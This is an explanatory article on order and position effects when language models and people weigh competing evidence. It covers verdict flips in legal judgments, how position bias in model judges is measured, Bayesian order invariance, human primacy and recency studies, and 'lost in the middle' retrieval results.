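# Order and position effects when language models weigh competing arguments

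## What is an order effect, and how is one measured?

An order effect is a change in a person's or a model's conclusion caused only by the order in which the same material appears. Psychologists have long studied order effects in people, but they also occur in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They matter whenever a model weighs competing arguments, such as when it compares two essays, answers a question from documents that disagree, or summarises several hundred responses to a public consultation.

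In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured an order effect in legal decisions. They took fifteen appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed, and had language models write arguments for each side. They then gave another model the facts, the legal question and one argument per party, and told it to decide as a court in that jurisdiction would. Later they sent the same material with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. The reversal changed nothing of legal significance, but across twenty models and settings it changed the winner in between 11% and 58% of trials.

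The real judges split on these cases, so there is no agreed answer to check the model against. The fault is still detectable because the model's two answers contradict each other.

### Some vocabulary

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The prompt is all the input the model receives before it answers, including the instructions, the question and any material to consider. The context window is the most text a model can take in at once. A model judge is a language model used to compare or score answers, arguments or parties, as in the legal experiment. Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out extended reasoning before answering.

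A prompt is a single sequence of text, so one document must come first even when the evidence has no natural order. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) treats this as a general problem because a person or program must choose an order before the model can process the evidence, and that choice is usually arbitrary.

### Missing a passage and misweighing it

Position can cause two kinds of error, which need different tests. In a retrieval failure, the model answers as if a fact in the prompt were absent. The best-known pattern is "lost in the middle", where accuracy is lower when the needed passage is in the middle of a long input. In a weighing failure, the model uses both competing passages but gives one too much or too little weight because of its position.

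Two experiments in Li, Li and colleagues (2026), *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, come close to isolating each failure. In one, the researchers placed twenty documents before a question and moved the only document containing the answer among five positions. A drop in accuracy there mostly means that the model missed the document. In the other, they used exam questions with four options and moved the correct option from (A) through (D). The model doesn't have to search for four short options right beside the question, so a score that changes with the correct option's position suggests a preference for a position or a letter. The two effects can differ in size. With Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, accuracy in English varied across positions by 15.3 points in the exam questions (when the model answered directly, without examples) and by 6.8 points in the document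 task.

The legal trials look like weighing failures, because the prompts held only a short statement of facts and two arguments, well within what current models can handle. Suttle and Lillis did not check, however, that each model had registered both arguments. A rough check would be to ask the model to restate each side's case before deciding. If it restates both accurately in either order and the verdict still changes with the order, retrieval is not the problem.

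### What order should do

An order effect can be called an error only against some standard for how order should affect a judgment, and probability theory provides one. The Bayes factor of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely that evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, a reasoner should multiply the odds on the claim by that factor.

Suppose the odds start even, at 1:1. One piece of evidence has a Bayes factor of 4 and favours the claim. Another has a factor of 1/2 and counts against it. Taking the favourable piece first, the odds go to 4:1 and then to 2:1. Taking the unfavourable piece first, they go to 1:2 and then, again, to 2:1. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

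log(final odds) = log(starting odds) + log(first Bayes factor) + log(second Bayes factor)

*BaRe-Mem* (2026) contains a short proof that the order of observations does not affect the estimate in a system that tracks how reliable its sources are. The observations enter the estimate only through sums, and a sum is the same in any order.

The simple addition assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, learning one piece does not help us predict the other. Two witnesses who compared notes are not independent, so the second witness's testimony should move the odds less than it would have alone. The order in which the witnesses speak affects how much each one moves the odds, but not the total.

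Now take a reasoner who gives whatever comes first a third of its proper weight on the log scale. With the favourable evidence first, the odds end at about 0.8 to 1, a probability of 44%. With the unfavourable evidence first, they end at about 3.2 to 1, or 76%. The reasoner missed nothing and still reached opposite conclusions from one body of evidence. This is recency, greater influence of what comes last. Its opposite, greater influence of what comes first, is primacy. (Psychologists use both words for memory as well.)

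Order sometimes carries information, so a model may be right to change its conclusion when the material is shuffled. A rebuttal makes sense only in relation to the argument it answers, the later of two reports on a river's level should count for more about the level today, and first place in a ranked list reflects the ranker's opinion. Experimenters can avoid this problem by writing the information into the text itself, for example by dating each report or naming the argument that a rebuttal answers. Shuffling then removes none of this information, so it no longer justifies a different conclusion. The legal arguments don't have this problem, because the models that wrote them did not see each other's text and neither argument was a reply to the other.

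In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), the order of a fixed set of observations affected a language model's final state but not that of a Gaussian process, a common statistical method for estimating an unknown function. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) measured the size of an order effect in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* They put one strongly relevant experimental result at place 1, 4, 7 or 10 in a list of ten, filled the other places with the same neutral results in the same order, and had each model state the probability that a biological hypothesis was true. They measured changes in belief in decibans, a log-odds scale defined as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. Across seven models, putting the result first shifted the stated belief by between −0.27 and +1.01 decibans relative to the result's average effect in the later places. The largest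 shift would raise a probability of 50% to about 56%.

That is small, but the rest of the list was neutral padding with no arguments for the other side, so the result is weak evidence about competing arguments. Igoe and colleagues tested conflicting evidence in another way. They presented a supporting result, a mirror-image refuting result, and then the pair together, to see whether the joint effect equalled the sum of the separate ones. GPT-5.6 Sol missed the sum by 0.26 decibans. Qwen3 without its reasoning mode missed by 7.54, which puts the odds out by a factor of nearly six. These figures average over both orders of the pair, so they measure a different fault from order effects. A model unaffected by order could still add up evidence badly.

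### Three measures

Igoe and colleagues recorded a probability, but most experiments record a choice, or a right or wrong answer. Those experiments mostly use three measures of order effects.

The accuracy gap across positions is the model's best score minus its worst as the correct item changes position. Li and colleagues use it for both of their tasks and compare it with an ideal of permutation invariance, which means giving the same answer whatever the order of the inputs. Calculating the gap requires an answer key. Because the gap compares averages, a model could get different questions right in each order, keep the same total, and show no gap. Chance alone can also produce a gap, because the best and worst of several noisy scores will usually differ. The document task had 500 questions per language. At 70% accuracy, five independent samples of that size would typically show a gap of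 almost 5 points even with no position effect. Using the same questions at every position shrinks that figure, by an amount that depends on how similar the answers are across positions, but a gap of 2 or 3 points is still weak evidence of a position effect.

The flip rate is the share of cases in which reversing the order changes the conclusion. It can be measured without knowing the correct answers. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, define it for a model judge that chooses between two answers, A and B. They run each pair once with A first and once with B first, and record whether A or B won each time. A judge that answers "the first one" both times has therefore picked different winners. A pair scores 1 if the two winners differ and 0 if they agree, and the flip rate is the average score.

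The first-shown pick rate is the share of verdicts that go to whichever option came first, counted over both orders. Both orders are needed because if the better answer always came first, even a judge that made no mistakes would pick the first answer every time.

Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs in both orders, which makes 400 verdicts. In 120 pairs the same answer wins both times. In 60 pairs the first-shown answer wins both times, and in the remaining 20 the second-shown answer does. The judge has flipped on 80 pairs of 200, a flip rate of 40%. As for the pick rate, each of the 120 stable pairs gives one verdict to the first-shown answer and one to the second-shown. The 60 pairs give two each to the first-shown, and the 20 give none. That makes 120 + 120 = 240 verdicts of 400, or 60%. Now let the 80 flips fall evenly, 40 each way:

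| | Flips split 60/20 | Flips split 40/40 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the same winner in both orders | 120 | 120 |
| First-shown wins both times | 60 | 40 |
| Second-shown wins both times | 20 | 40 |
| Flip rate | 40% | 40% |
| First-shown pick rate | 60% | 50% |

A pick rate of 50% can look fair while hiding the same instability. The pick rate equals one half plus (F − S)/2N, where N is the number of pairs, and F and S count the pairs in which the model picks the first-shown and second-shown answer, respectively, both times. The pick rate therefore differs from one half by at most half the flip rate.

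Both situations occur in practice. In the legal experiment, GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning chose the first-shown party in 51.3% of verdicts, close to an even split, but changed its verdict in 57.8% of trials when the order was swapped. Mistral Small changed its verdict less often, in 35.4% of trials, but chose the first-shown party in only 35.3% of verdicts. By the formula, about 32 of those 35 percentage points of changed verdicts come from trials in which the second-shown party won both times. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that when Claude Haiku 4.5 judged pairs of text summaries, the second-shown summary won in both orders for 794 pairs and the first-shown summary for only one.

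Strictly, only the lopsided pattern is position bias, a systematic tendency to favour or neglect material because of its position. The literature uses the term loosely, and names for related measures vary. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early and influential study, reported "consistency", the share of cases in which the verdict does not flip. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists "conflict rate" for the share in which it does. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) calls that share "inconsistency" and treats it as positional bias, whereas *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses "position bias" for the average lean and "position sensitivity" for how often verdicts reverse. Because of these differences, one paper can correctly report a large "position bias" for a model while another correctly reports a negligible one.

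Ties complicate the measurement further. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measure the lean as the distance between one half and the share of verdicts that the first answer wins. For Qwen 3 8B they report a lean of 0.192 and a flip rate of 0.189, which violates the bound from the last formula, probably because their judges could also declare a tie. A judge that declares many ties gives the first answer fewer than half of its verdicts without favouring the second.

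The flip rate is also limited because it depends on the cases as much as on the model. A shift of one deciban reverses a verdict only if the two sides were already nearly level. A model with the same underlying tilt will flip often on close disputes and hardly ever on easy ones, so flip rates from different test sets are not directly comparable.

### How much would change anyway?

Language models can give different answers to an identical prompt, so part of any flip rate may have nothing to do with order. To measure that part, an experiment needs a baseline that reruns the same prompts with the order unchanged and counts how often the answer changes.

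Suppose a model choosing between two options gives its usual answer with probability p, independently on each run. Two runs differ if only the first gives the usual answer or only the second does. Each case has probability p(1 − p), so the total is 2p(1 − p). A model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time will therefore contradict itself on 18% of reruns, almost twice the 10% rate at which it gives the other answer. The figure is highest at p = 0.5, where it reaches 50%.

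Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always produces its likeliest next token, should in theory remove this noise. It can when researchers run the models on their own hardware. Shaik and colleagues did this with four small open models, and no verdict changed when they reran 100 pairs in the same order. Swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 of the same 100, so order accounts for all of those flips. On commercial cloud services, some noise remains even at temperature zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, sent identical prompts ten times to four model judges at that setting, and between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts differed from run to run, depending on the judge and the test set. Suspected causes include rounding differences when a server processes many requests together, but Ayyagari did not isolate them. The noise was concentrated in certain items. On those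 where Gemini 2.5 Pro ever changed its verdict, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

A judge whose verdicts rarely change between reruns can still be biased by order. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B's individual runs matched its own majority verdict 99.5% of the time, which implies that reruns disagree about 1% of the time. Order therefore causes almost all of its 18.9% flip rate. MiniMax M2.7 had a similar flip rate, 18.1%, but its runs matched its majority verdict only 94.3% of the time. This implies rerun disagreement of roughly 11%, which could account for more than half of its flips.

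Suttle and Lillis estimated noise from how often each model gave its most common answer when it had the facts but no arguments, rather than by rerunning prompts in the same order. They conclude that order moved verdicts well beyond this noise in almost all cases, which is a bit too strong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the larger of its two reasoning budgets, gave its most common answer 92% of the time. Two runs would therefore differ 14.7% of the time if every case were equally uncertain, or 8% of the time if all the uncertainty were in a few toss-up cases. The model's actual flip rate was 11.2%, so noise could explain it. The evidence is clearer for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its larger reasoning budget, which gave its most common answer 97% of the time. Noise would account for at most 6% disagreement, and the model flipped on 18%. By the same calculation, noise could explain the flip rates in five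 of the twenty set-ups. In the other fifteen, the flip rate exceeds even the higher noise estimate, though only just in one. The baseline itself might be too high or too low, because arguments might make a model more or less settled than the bare facts do, and nobody has measured which.

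## How does the order of arguments affect people, and do models behave alike?

Psychologists have studied primacy and recency in memory, by testing which items people recall, and in judgment, by testing which items influence their opinions. Findings about memory don't necessarily apply to persuasion.

### Memory for lists

In a free-recall experiment, people hear a list of unrelated words and then write down as many as they can, in any order. In Bennet Murdock's 1962 experiments, the standard reference, people recalled the last few words best, the first few next best, and those in the middle worst. A plot of recall against position is a lopsided U, known as the serial-position curve.

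In 1966 Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz showed that the two ends of the curve have different causes. They had people count aloud briefly between the list and the recall test. Counting removed the advantage of the last words but left that of the first words largely intact. The usual explanation is that the last words are still in short-term memory when the test begins, and counting pushes them out. The first words have been rehearsed the most, so they have already reached long-term memory. Glanzer and Cunitz could not have separated these causes from the curve alone, so they had to change something that affected only one end.

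### First impressions

In the classic experiment on order and judgment, Asch (1946, *Forming impressions of personality*) read 34 people a description of a person as intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious. Another 24 people heard the same adjectives in reverse order. Most of the first group described an able person with some shortcomings, while most of the second described someone whose problems held back their abilities. This is a primacy effect, meaning that earlier information had more influence, and forgetting is an unlikely cause with only six adjectives.

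Asch then read the list to a new group of 24, with "envious" first, and had them write a sketch of the person. He repeated the exercise with "intelligent" first, and fourteen said their impression had changed. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because Asch asked people to compare their two impressions and had no control group that heard the same list twice. Some of the ten who reported no change said they had waited for the whole list before forming a view.

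Asch thought that people formed an impression from the first adjectives and interpreted the later ones to fit it. "Impulsive" sounded like a strength after "intelligent" and like a fault after "envious". To test this, he gave 52 people the first three adjectives as a description of one person and the last three as a description of another, then told them that both lists described the same person. Thirty-two had difficulty combining the two, compared with 9 of 24 who had heard all six adjectives as one description from the start. If Asch was right, order can change what a piece of evidence means to the listener, as well as how much it counts.

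The first item does not always have the most influence. In another experiment, Asch put one dubious trait, "evasive", at the end or the beginning of a list of favourable ones. The favourable-first list still tended to give the better impression, but less clearly. Some people who heard "evasive" last dismissed it, while others said it completely changed their view of the person.

Later work suggests that the effect is real but small. Sullivan (2019), in *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation*, ran five experiments with 2,882 participants in total and found a small primacy effect. She also tested whether people treat first place as a hint from the speaker about what matters most, which would make the order effect partly reasonable. She told some participants that a person had compiled the list and others that a computer had put it in random order, which would carry no such hint. She found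 no evidence that hints explained the effect.

FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two other replications of Asch's paper, one of them a failure. The failed replication tested a different claim, that the trait "warm" dominates an impression, so it does not count against the order effect. A more relevant negative result comes from *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020), which used preregistered analyses, chosen in advance. When people judged others' actual behaviour across several situations, their overall impressions followed the later situations more closely. Primacy in lists of adjectives may therefore be weak evidence of how people judge richer material.

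### Two sides of a case

In 1959, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell tested order effects with material closer to a dispute, the transcript of a damages case over a defective vaporizer. According to LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*, they put everything supporting the plaintiff in one block and everything supporting the other side in another, then varied the timing. When people took in both blocks in succession, there was no order effect if they judged immediately, but the first side had the advantage if they judged a week later. When the blocks were a week apart and people judged immediately after the second, the second side had the advantage.

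One explanation, which the encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects* attributes to persuasion researchers of the time, is that the first message interferes with how people process the second but also fades sooner. If both are true, the two effects could roughly cancel when people judge at once. If people wait a week before judging, both messages have faded and only the interference still matters, which favors the first message. If the week falls between the messages instead, the second is much fresher, which favors the second. Delay after the last item therefore affects messages much as it affects word lists. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014) describes the general pattern in experiments on presentation order as recency when people answer soon and primacy when they answer much later.

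Later studies of mock trials have found effects in both directions. In *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, Pennington (1982) argued that earlier experiments had simulated courtroom procedure badly. Her own experiment kept the structure of a real criminal trial and found primacy, meaning that earlier evidence had more influence. In a 2020 study by Christoph Engel and colleagues, which Stetson University's *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022) summarises for trial lawyers, later evidence had more influence on mock jurors. The researchers had expected that asking jurors partway through which way they leaned would strengthen primacy by giving them an early view to defend, but it did not.

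### The belief-adjustment model

In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model to explain why some experiments find primacy and others recency. It assumes that people adjust their current belief as evidence arrives, and that the size of the adjustment depends on that belief. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call this a contrast or surprise effect. The more strongly someone believes a claim, the more a negative item lowers the belief and the less a positive item raises it.

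The version for judging whether a claim is true, which *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) sets out, uses a belief between 0 and 1 and gives each item a strength between −1 and 1:

new belief = old belief + weight × strength

For negative evidence, the weight is the old belief. For positive evidence, it is one minus the old belief, which is the room left for belief to rise. (Hogarth and Einhorn also allow people to differ in their sensitivity to evidence for and against, which this example ignores.)

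Suppose belief starts at 0.5, and a person hears one argument for the claim and one against, with strengths of 0.5 and −0.5:

For, then against: 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75, then 0.75 − (0.75 × 0.5) = 0.375

Against, then for: 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.25, then 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.5) = 0.625

The last argument has more influence in both orders, although the two are equally strong. Under Bayes' rule, an argument that raises a belief from 0.5 to 0.75 has a Bayes factor of 3, and an equally strong opposing argument should return the belief to 0.5. In the model, the opposing argument counts as a factor of 3 against the claim when it comes first and a factor of 5 when it comes second, because it lowers belief more when belief is higher.

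The gap between the two final beliefs in this example is 0.25. In general, if the supporting argument has strength a and the opposing one has strength −b, the gap is a × b, whatever the starting belief. So the model predicts almost no order effect when either argument is very weak and a large one when both are strong. It predicts none when every item points the same way. For example, each supporting argument removes a fixed fraction of the remaining doubt, so the same amount of doubt is left whatever the order.

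*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested these predictions. People showed recency when the evidence conflicted, and the effect was stronger when the conflicting items were further apart in value. It persisted even after training meant to help people understand the task.

The model can also explain why a weak supporting argument sometimes lowers belief. The simple version measures strength from zero, so any support raises belief. Craig McKenzie and colleagues suggested in 2002 that people may measure it from a higher point. If that point is 0.2, an argument of strength 0.1 falls short by 0.1 and counts as negative evidence, so a belief of 0.5 would drop to 0.45.

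### When people form their view

The calculations above all assume that the person updates after each argument. Hogarth and Einhorn thought that people who judge only once, at the end, might first combine all the evidence into an overall assessment and then adjust their belief once. Two equally strong opposing arguments would then have a combined strength of zero, and belief would stay at 0.5 in either order.

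Any order effect then has to come from how people combine the evidence. Suppose the first argument gets 60% of the weight and the second gets 40%. With the supporting argument first, the combined strength is (0.6 × 0.5) − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.1, and belief rises to 0.55. With the opposing argument first, belief falls to 0.45. This is primacy, which Hogarth and Einhorn expected when people judge a short, simple series once at the end, as they did with Asch's adjectives.

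A simpler task shows the same difference in procedure. *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (2016) recounts that Hogarth and Einhorn studied people estimating the average of a sequence of numbers. When people gave a new estimate after every number, their answers fitted a rule that keeps one running value and moves it part of the way towards each new number. Someone who always moves halfway gives the last number half of the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. People who answered only at the end behaved more as if they had stored some of the numbers and averaged them, which does not inherently favour the last number.

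People don't always form a judgment when an experimenter asks for one. Some of Asch's participants said they had waited until the end of the list to form theirs, and they reported no order effect. Hogarth and Einhorn, by contrast, expected people to update as they went along when each item was long or complicated, even if nobody asked for an interim view. That would explain why mock jurors who give only a final verdict often still show recency. Memory may also contribute. A 2005 jury study by Costabile and Klein found that incriminating evidence led to more guilty verdicts when it came late, and attributed this to jurors remembering it better.

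### Early tests on language models

The first studies of serial position in language models looked mostly for primacy and recency, the effects known from research on people. In 2023 Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT a list of labels and a short text, such as a request for a new PIN, and asked which label matched. The model chose labels near the top of the list too often. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) points out that early labels in this line of work also have low numbers, which a model could favour simply because they are more common in text than high ones. In *Serial Position Effects of Large Language Models*, Guo and Vosoughi (2024) tested a range of tasks and models and found that primacy and recency effects were widespread.

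Models can show both effects across a large set of tasks without responding to order as people do. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) compared the two more directly by adapting Asch's adjective lists to ask commercial models about pairs of candidates. When models rated the two candidates differently, they clearly preferred the one whose negative adjectives came first, while Asch's participants tended to favour the opposite order. The models seem to have given more weight to the favourable adjectives that came last, so they showed recency on material that produces primacy in people.

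### The same cases for people and models

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave two OpenAI models the same six simplified Polish criminal cases that an earlier study had given to people. The 120 human participants included judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and people without legal training. Each case presented a block of incriminating evidence and a block of exonerating evidence, in either order. Each person or model then rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In half of the conditions, they also gave a rating between the two blocks.

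| Average final guilt rating | Exonerating evidence last | Incriminating evidence last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, one rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People, with a midway rating | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, with a midway rating | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, with a midway rating | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

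All three showed recency, and it was stronger after a midway rating. The belief-adjustment model predicts this for people, since a midway rating forces them to update step by step. The differences in the table are approximate, because some defendants looked far guiltier than others and the mix of cases varied slightly between conditions. Both effects remained in people and in each model after adjusting for the case.

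The midway rating also affected people and GPT-4o differently. Among people, it moved the final rating towards whichever evidence came last, lowering it in one order and raising it in the other. In GPT-4o, it raised the final rating in both orders, by 0.70 and 1.27 points, so rating guilt once seems to have made the model rate it higher the second time. Bessis and colleagues suggest that the model may have anchored on its earlier answer, which stayed in the conversation. They propose asking a neutral question at the midpoint instead. If final ratings still rose, the cause would be the extra step rather than the judgment of guilt.

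Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths (2026), in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, studied a similar question in many more models and reached a different answer. Order affects people differently depending on whether they update their judgment as the evidence arrives or only at the end, and they tested whether timing matters in the same way for models. Across many models, the biases ran in the opposite direction to people's. Newer models had stronger biases than their predecessors.

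Both results conflict with those of Bessis and colleagues, who found that models leaned the same way as people and that the newer model had the smaller order effect. The disagreement about newer models is easier to resolve, because Bessis and colleagues compared two releases from one company, and a trend across many models can have exceptions. The disagreement about direction is harder to resolve, and the tasks may be part of the reason. Legal cases with two long blocks of evidence produce recency in people even when they judge only once, so a model that generally leans towards recency would match people on those cases. The same model would differ from people on short lists, where people tend towards primacy, as in the test with Asch's adjectives. For now, it isn't safe to assume either that models share the human pattern or that they reverse it.

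### Does a similar curve mean a similar cause?

Even where people and models show the same effect, the causes may differ. The standard explanation for why people recall the last words of a list well is that those words are still in short-term memory, and a few seconds of counting can displace them. A typical language model has the whole prompt available when it answers. Miller and Campbell's participants waited a week between the last argument and the question, but no time passes for a model in this way, and the nearest equivalent is more text. Reversing two blocks of evidence changes both their order and their positions in the prompt, so Bessis and colleagues suggest adding filler to separate the effects of order and position.

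Models might have learned a preference for later material from human writing. Bessis and colleagues note that later statements in ordinary language often update or conclude what came before. A model trained on such text could give later statements extra weight because of how people write, even if it doesn't remember or judge as people do.

But a network can develop a human-looking bias without learning it from people. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* reports primacy in networks trained on no human text, only on an artificial memory task based on experiments with humans and other animals. These were state-space models, which compress what they have read into a running summary. Most chatbots use transformers, which can look back at each earlier token, so the experiment doesn't show where a chatbot's primacy comes from.

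People and models can both show recency but differ in how past outcomes affect their choices. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), people and models from the Gemini and GPT families chose repeatedly between options and saw the payoffs. Both showed recency. The models' choices closely followed the outcome of the previous trial and had little relation to earlier ones. In one task, two trials after the better option had paid off, the models chose it only 50–55% of the time, close to chance. People drew on a longer stretch of experience, and their sensitivity to a rare outcome grew for a while over the following trials before it faded.

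The best evidence that order effects have the same cause in people and models would be that both respond the same way to the same intervention, such as the counting task that removed recency but left primacy intact. The closest test so far is the midway rating, which increased recency in people and in both of OpenAI's models. But it also raised GPT-4o's ratings of guilt regardless of order, which it did not do in people. This suggests that judging twice affects GPT-4o at least partly through a different process.

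## Do models still overlook the middle of a long text?

In 2023, several leading language models answered questions best when the passage they needed was near the start or end of a long prompt and worst when it was in the middle, much as people recalling a word list tend to forget the middle. Newer models often show a smaller drop in the middle, or none, when they only have to look something up. Position still affects many of them, though, and the weakest position is not always the middle.

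### The 2023 experiment

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia passage that answered it. For each question they also collected distractors, passages that a search system rated as relevant but that did not contain the answer. A prompt held 10, 20 or 30 passages of up to 100 tokens each, followed by the question. The researchers moved the passage with the answer from place to place, and counted an output as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it. With 20 passages, the accuracy of four of the models was as follows:

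| Place of the right passage | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 1.3 | MPT-30B-Instruct | LongChat-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75.8% | 59.9% | 53.7% | 68.6% |
| Fifth | 57.2% | 55.9% | 51.8% | 57.4% |
| Tenth | 53.8% | 56.8% | 52.2% | 55.3% |
| Fifteenth | 55.4% | 57.2% | 52.7% | 52.5% |
| Last | 63.2% | 60.1% | 56.3% | 55.0% |
| No passages at all | 56.1% | 48.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Only the right passage | 88.3% | 76.1% | 81.9% | 83.4% |

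OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 22 points of accuracy when the passage containing the answer moved from first place to tenth. With the answer in tenth place, it did slightly worse than when it had no passages and had to answer from memory. The prompt included an instruction to use only the search results, which may have kept the model from relying on its memory.

The U-shaped curve fits that model best. The accuracy of Claude 1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct varied by less than 5 points across positions, and LongChat-13B gained little from having the right passage last. For Claude and MPT, adding distractors lowered accuracy far more than moving the right passage did. MPT's accuracy fell from 81.9% with the right passage alone to 56.3% with that passage in its best position among twenty.

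Liu and colleagues had listed the distractors in order of relevance, so the order could reasonably have served as a cue that the best passage came first. They therefore shuffled the distractors and said in the prompt that the order was random. This flattened the curve slightly but did not remove it. The curve also varied with size among Meta's Llama 2 models. The smallest showed only a bias toward late passages, while the two larger ones showed the full U-shaped curve.

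To test lookup, the researchers replaced the passages with a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and asked for the partner of one of them. Claude 1.3 was almost perfect at every length. The larger-context version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 45.6% at its worst position among 300 pairs, but 100% when the prompt named the requested identifier before the list as well as after it. Stating the question twice barely changed the results with Wikipedia passages, probably because the main difficulty there was recognising which of twenty similar passages answered the question, rather than finding a string.

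### Repeating the test

In one run from *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can rediscover published findings, an agent repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 200 questions at each of twenty positions. Under a stricter scoring rule, accuracy was 53.4% across the first five positions, 42.7% in the middle and 45.1% across the last five. Early passages had a clear advantage, but the small recovery at the end could have been due to chance. The run only partly failed to replicate the original finding, because averaging over five positions would dilute an advantage that belongs mainly to the last one.

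*Lost in the Evidence?* (2026) examined why results on position have been so hard to reproduce. It compared order effects across many subsets of questions of different sizes and found that small subsets could hide or exaggerate an effect. The study then worked out how many questions gave stable trends and retested position effects on current models with sets of that size. It also traced discrepancies in a recent industry study to choices such as covering too few topics and using language models as graders. The effects of document order and prompt length depended strongly on the model and the quality of the search results.

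Other repetitions also differ on where models do worst. *Lost but Not Only in the Middle* (2025) tested four models with three kinds of distractor. The bias changed with the kind and number of documents and was not confined to the middle. In *RAG-Stress* (2026), which tested two models, answers near the end of the prompt did better than those at the beginning or in the middle, but there was no clear difference between the beginning and the middle. This pattern was clear only under the stricter of two instructions. Li and colleagues' document task, which moved one passage among twenty, produced gaps of about 2 to 7 points in English, well below GPT-3.5 Turbo's 22.

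### How full is the context window?

Some studies with inputs of around 100,000 tokens found no dip in the middle at all. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, proposed that the shape of the curve depends on how much of a model's context window the input fills. They tested six open models, with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, on four sets of 100 short problems. They padded each problem with irrelevant text and put the relevant facts at the start, in the middle or at the end. Their measure of the dip adds up how far each end is above the middle:

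dip = (accuracy at start − accuracy in middle) + (accuracy at end − accuracy in middle)

If accuracy at either end is no higher than in the middle, the dip counts as zero. For example, accuracies of 90% at the start, 70% in the middle and 85% at the end give a dip of 35 points.

The dip was largest in inputs that filled up to half of the context window. In longer inputs, accuracy at the start fell to the level of the middle or below, while accuracy at the end held up, so models did best with whatever came last. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark for long-context models, found a similar pattern in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with text near the end, and in long inputs they often did better with the middle than with the start.

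The halfway mark fits the 2023 results badly. Liu and colleagues' twenty-passage prompts averaged 2,946 tokens, about 72% of the standard GPT-3.5 Turbo's 4,000-token window but only 18% of the larger version's. Yet the two versions' accuracy never differed by more than 0.3 points, and both did best when the passage with the answer came first. So the halfway mark may hold for the six models that Veseli and colleagues tested without being a general rule. Or the change may depend on the length of the texts a model was trained on, which need not match the window its maker advertises. Veseli and colleagues suggest that the dip might come from training mostly on short texts.

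The same study also tried to separate finding a fact from reasoning with it. One problem stated that Julie is younger than Julian and that Samantha is younger than Julie. A lookup question asked whether Julie is younger than Julian, which the text states outright, and a reasoning question asked whether Samantha is younger than Julian. When a model got the lookup question right, it also got the reasoning question right 72% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. When it got the lookup question wrong, it got the reasoning question right 35% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Position also affected reasoning much less when the lookup had succeeded.

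Veseli and colleagues conclude that position bias in reasoning comes mostly from position bias in retrieval. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation, and something else about a particular prompt could have made both questions harder. However, some of the correct lookup answers must have been lucky guesses, so the real link could be stronger than the measured one.

### What surrounds the passage

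In most of these experiments, researchers planted one right passage among wrong or irrelevant ones. But in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers from documents that a search step has placed in the prompt, the search may return several right passages or none, along with others that only look right.

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, compared the two situations in four open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. For each test, one controlled and one realistic, they drew a separate 500 questions from each of three question sets. In the controlled test, they varied the position of one correct passage among four others that were unlikely to mislead the model. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy formed a shallow U across those positions, ranging from 79.0% to 82.7%.

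They then moved a "hard distractor" instead, a passage that does not contain the answer but leads the model to offer one more than 80% of the time when it is the only passage in the prompt. Placed among weaker distractors, it led the model to offer an answer 36–44% of the time at either end of the list, where correct passages had also helped more, and 28–34% of the time in between.

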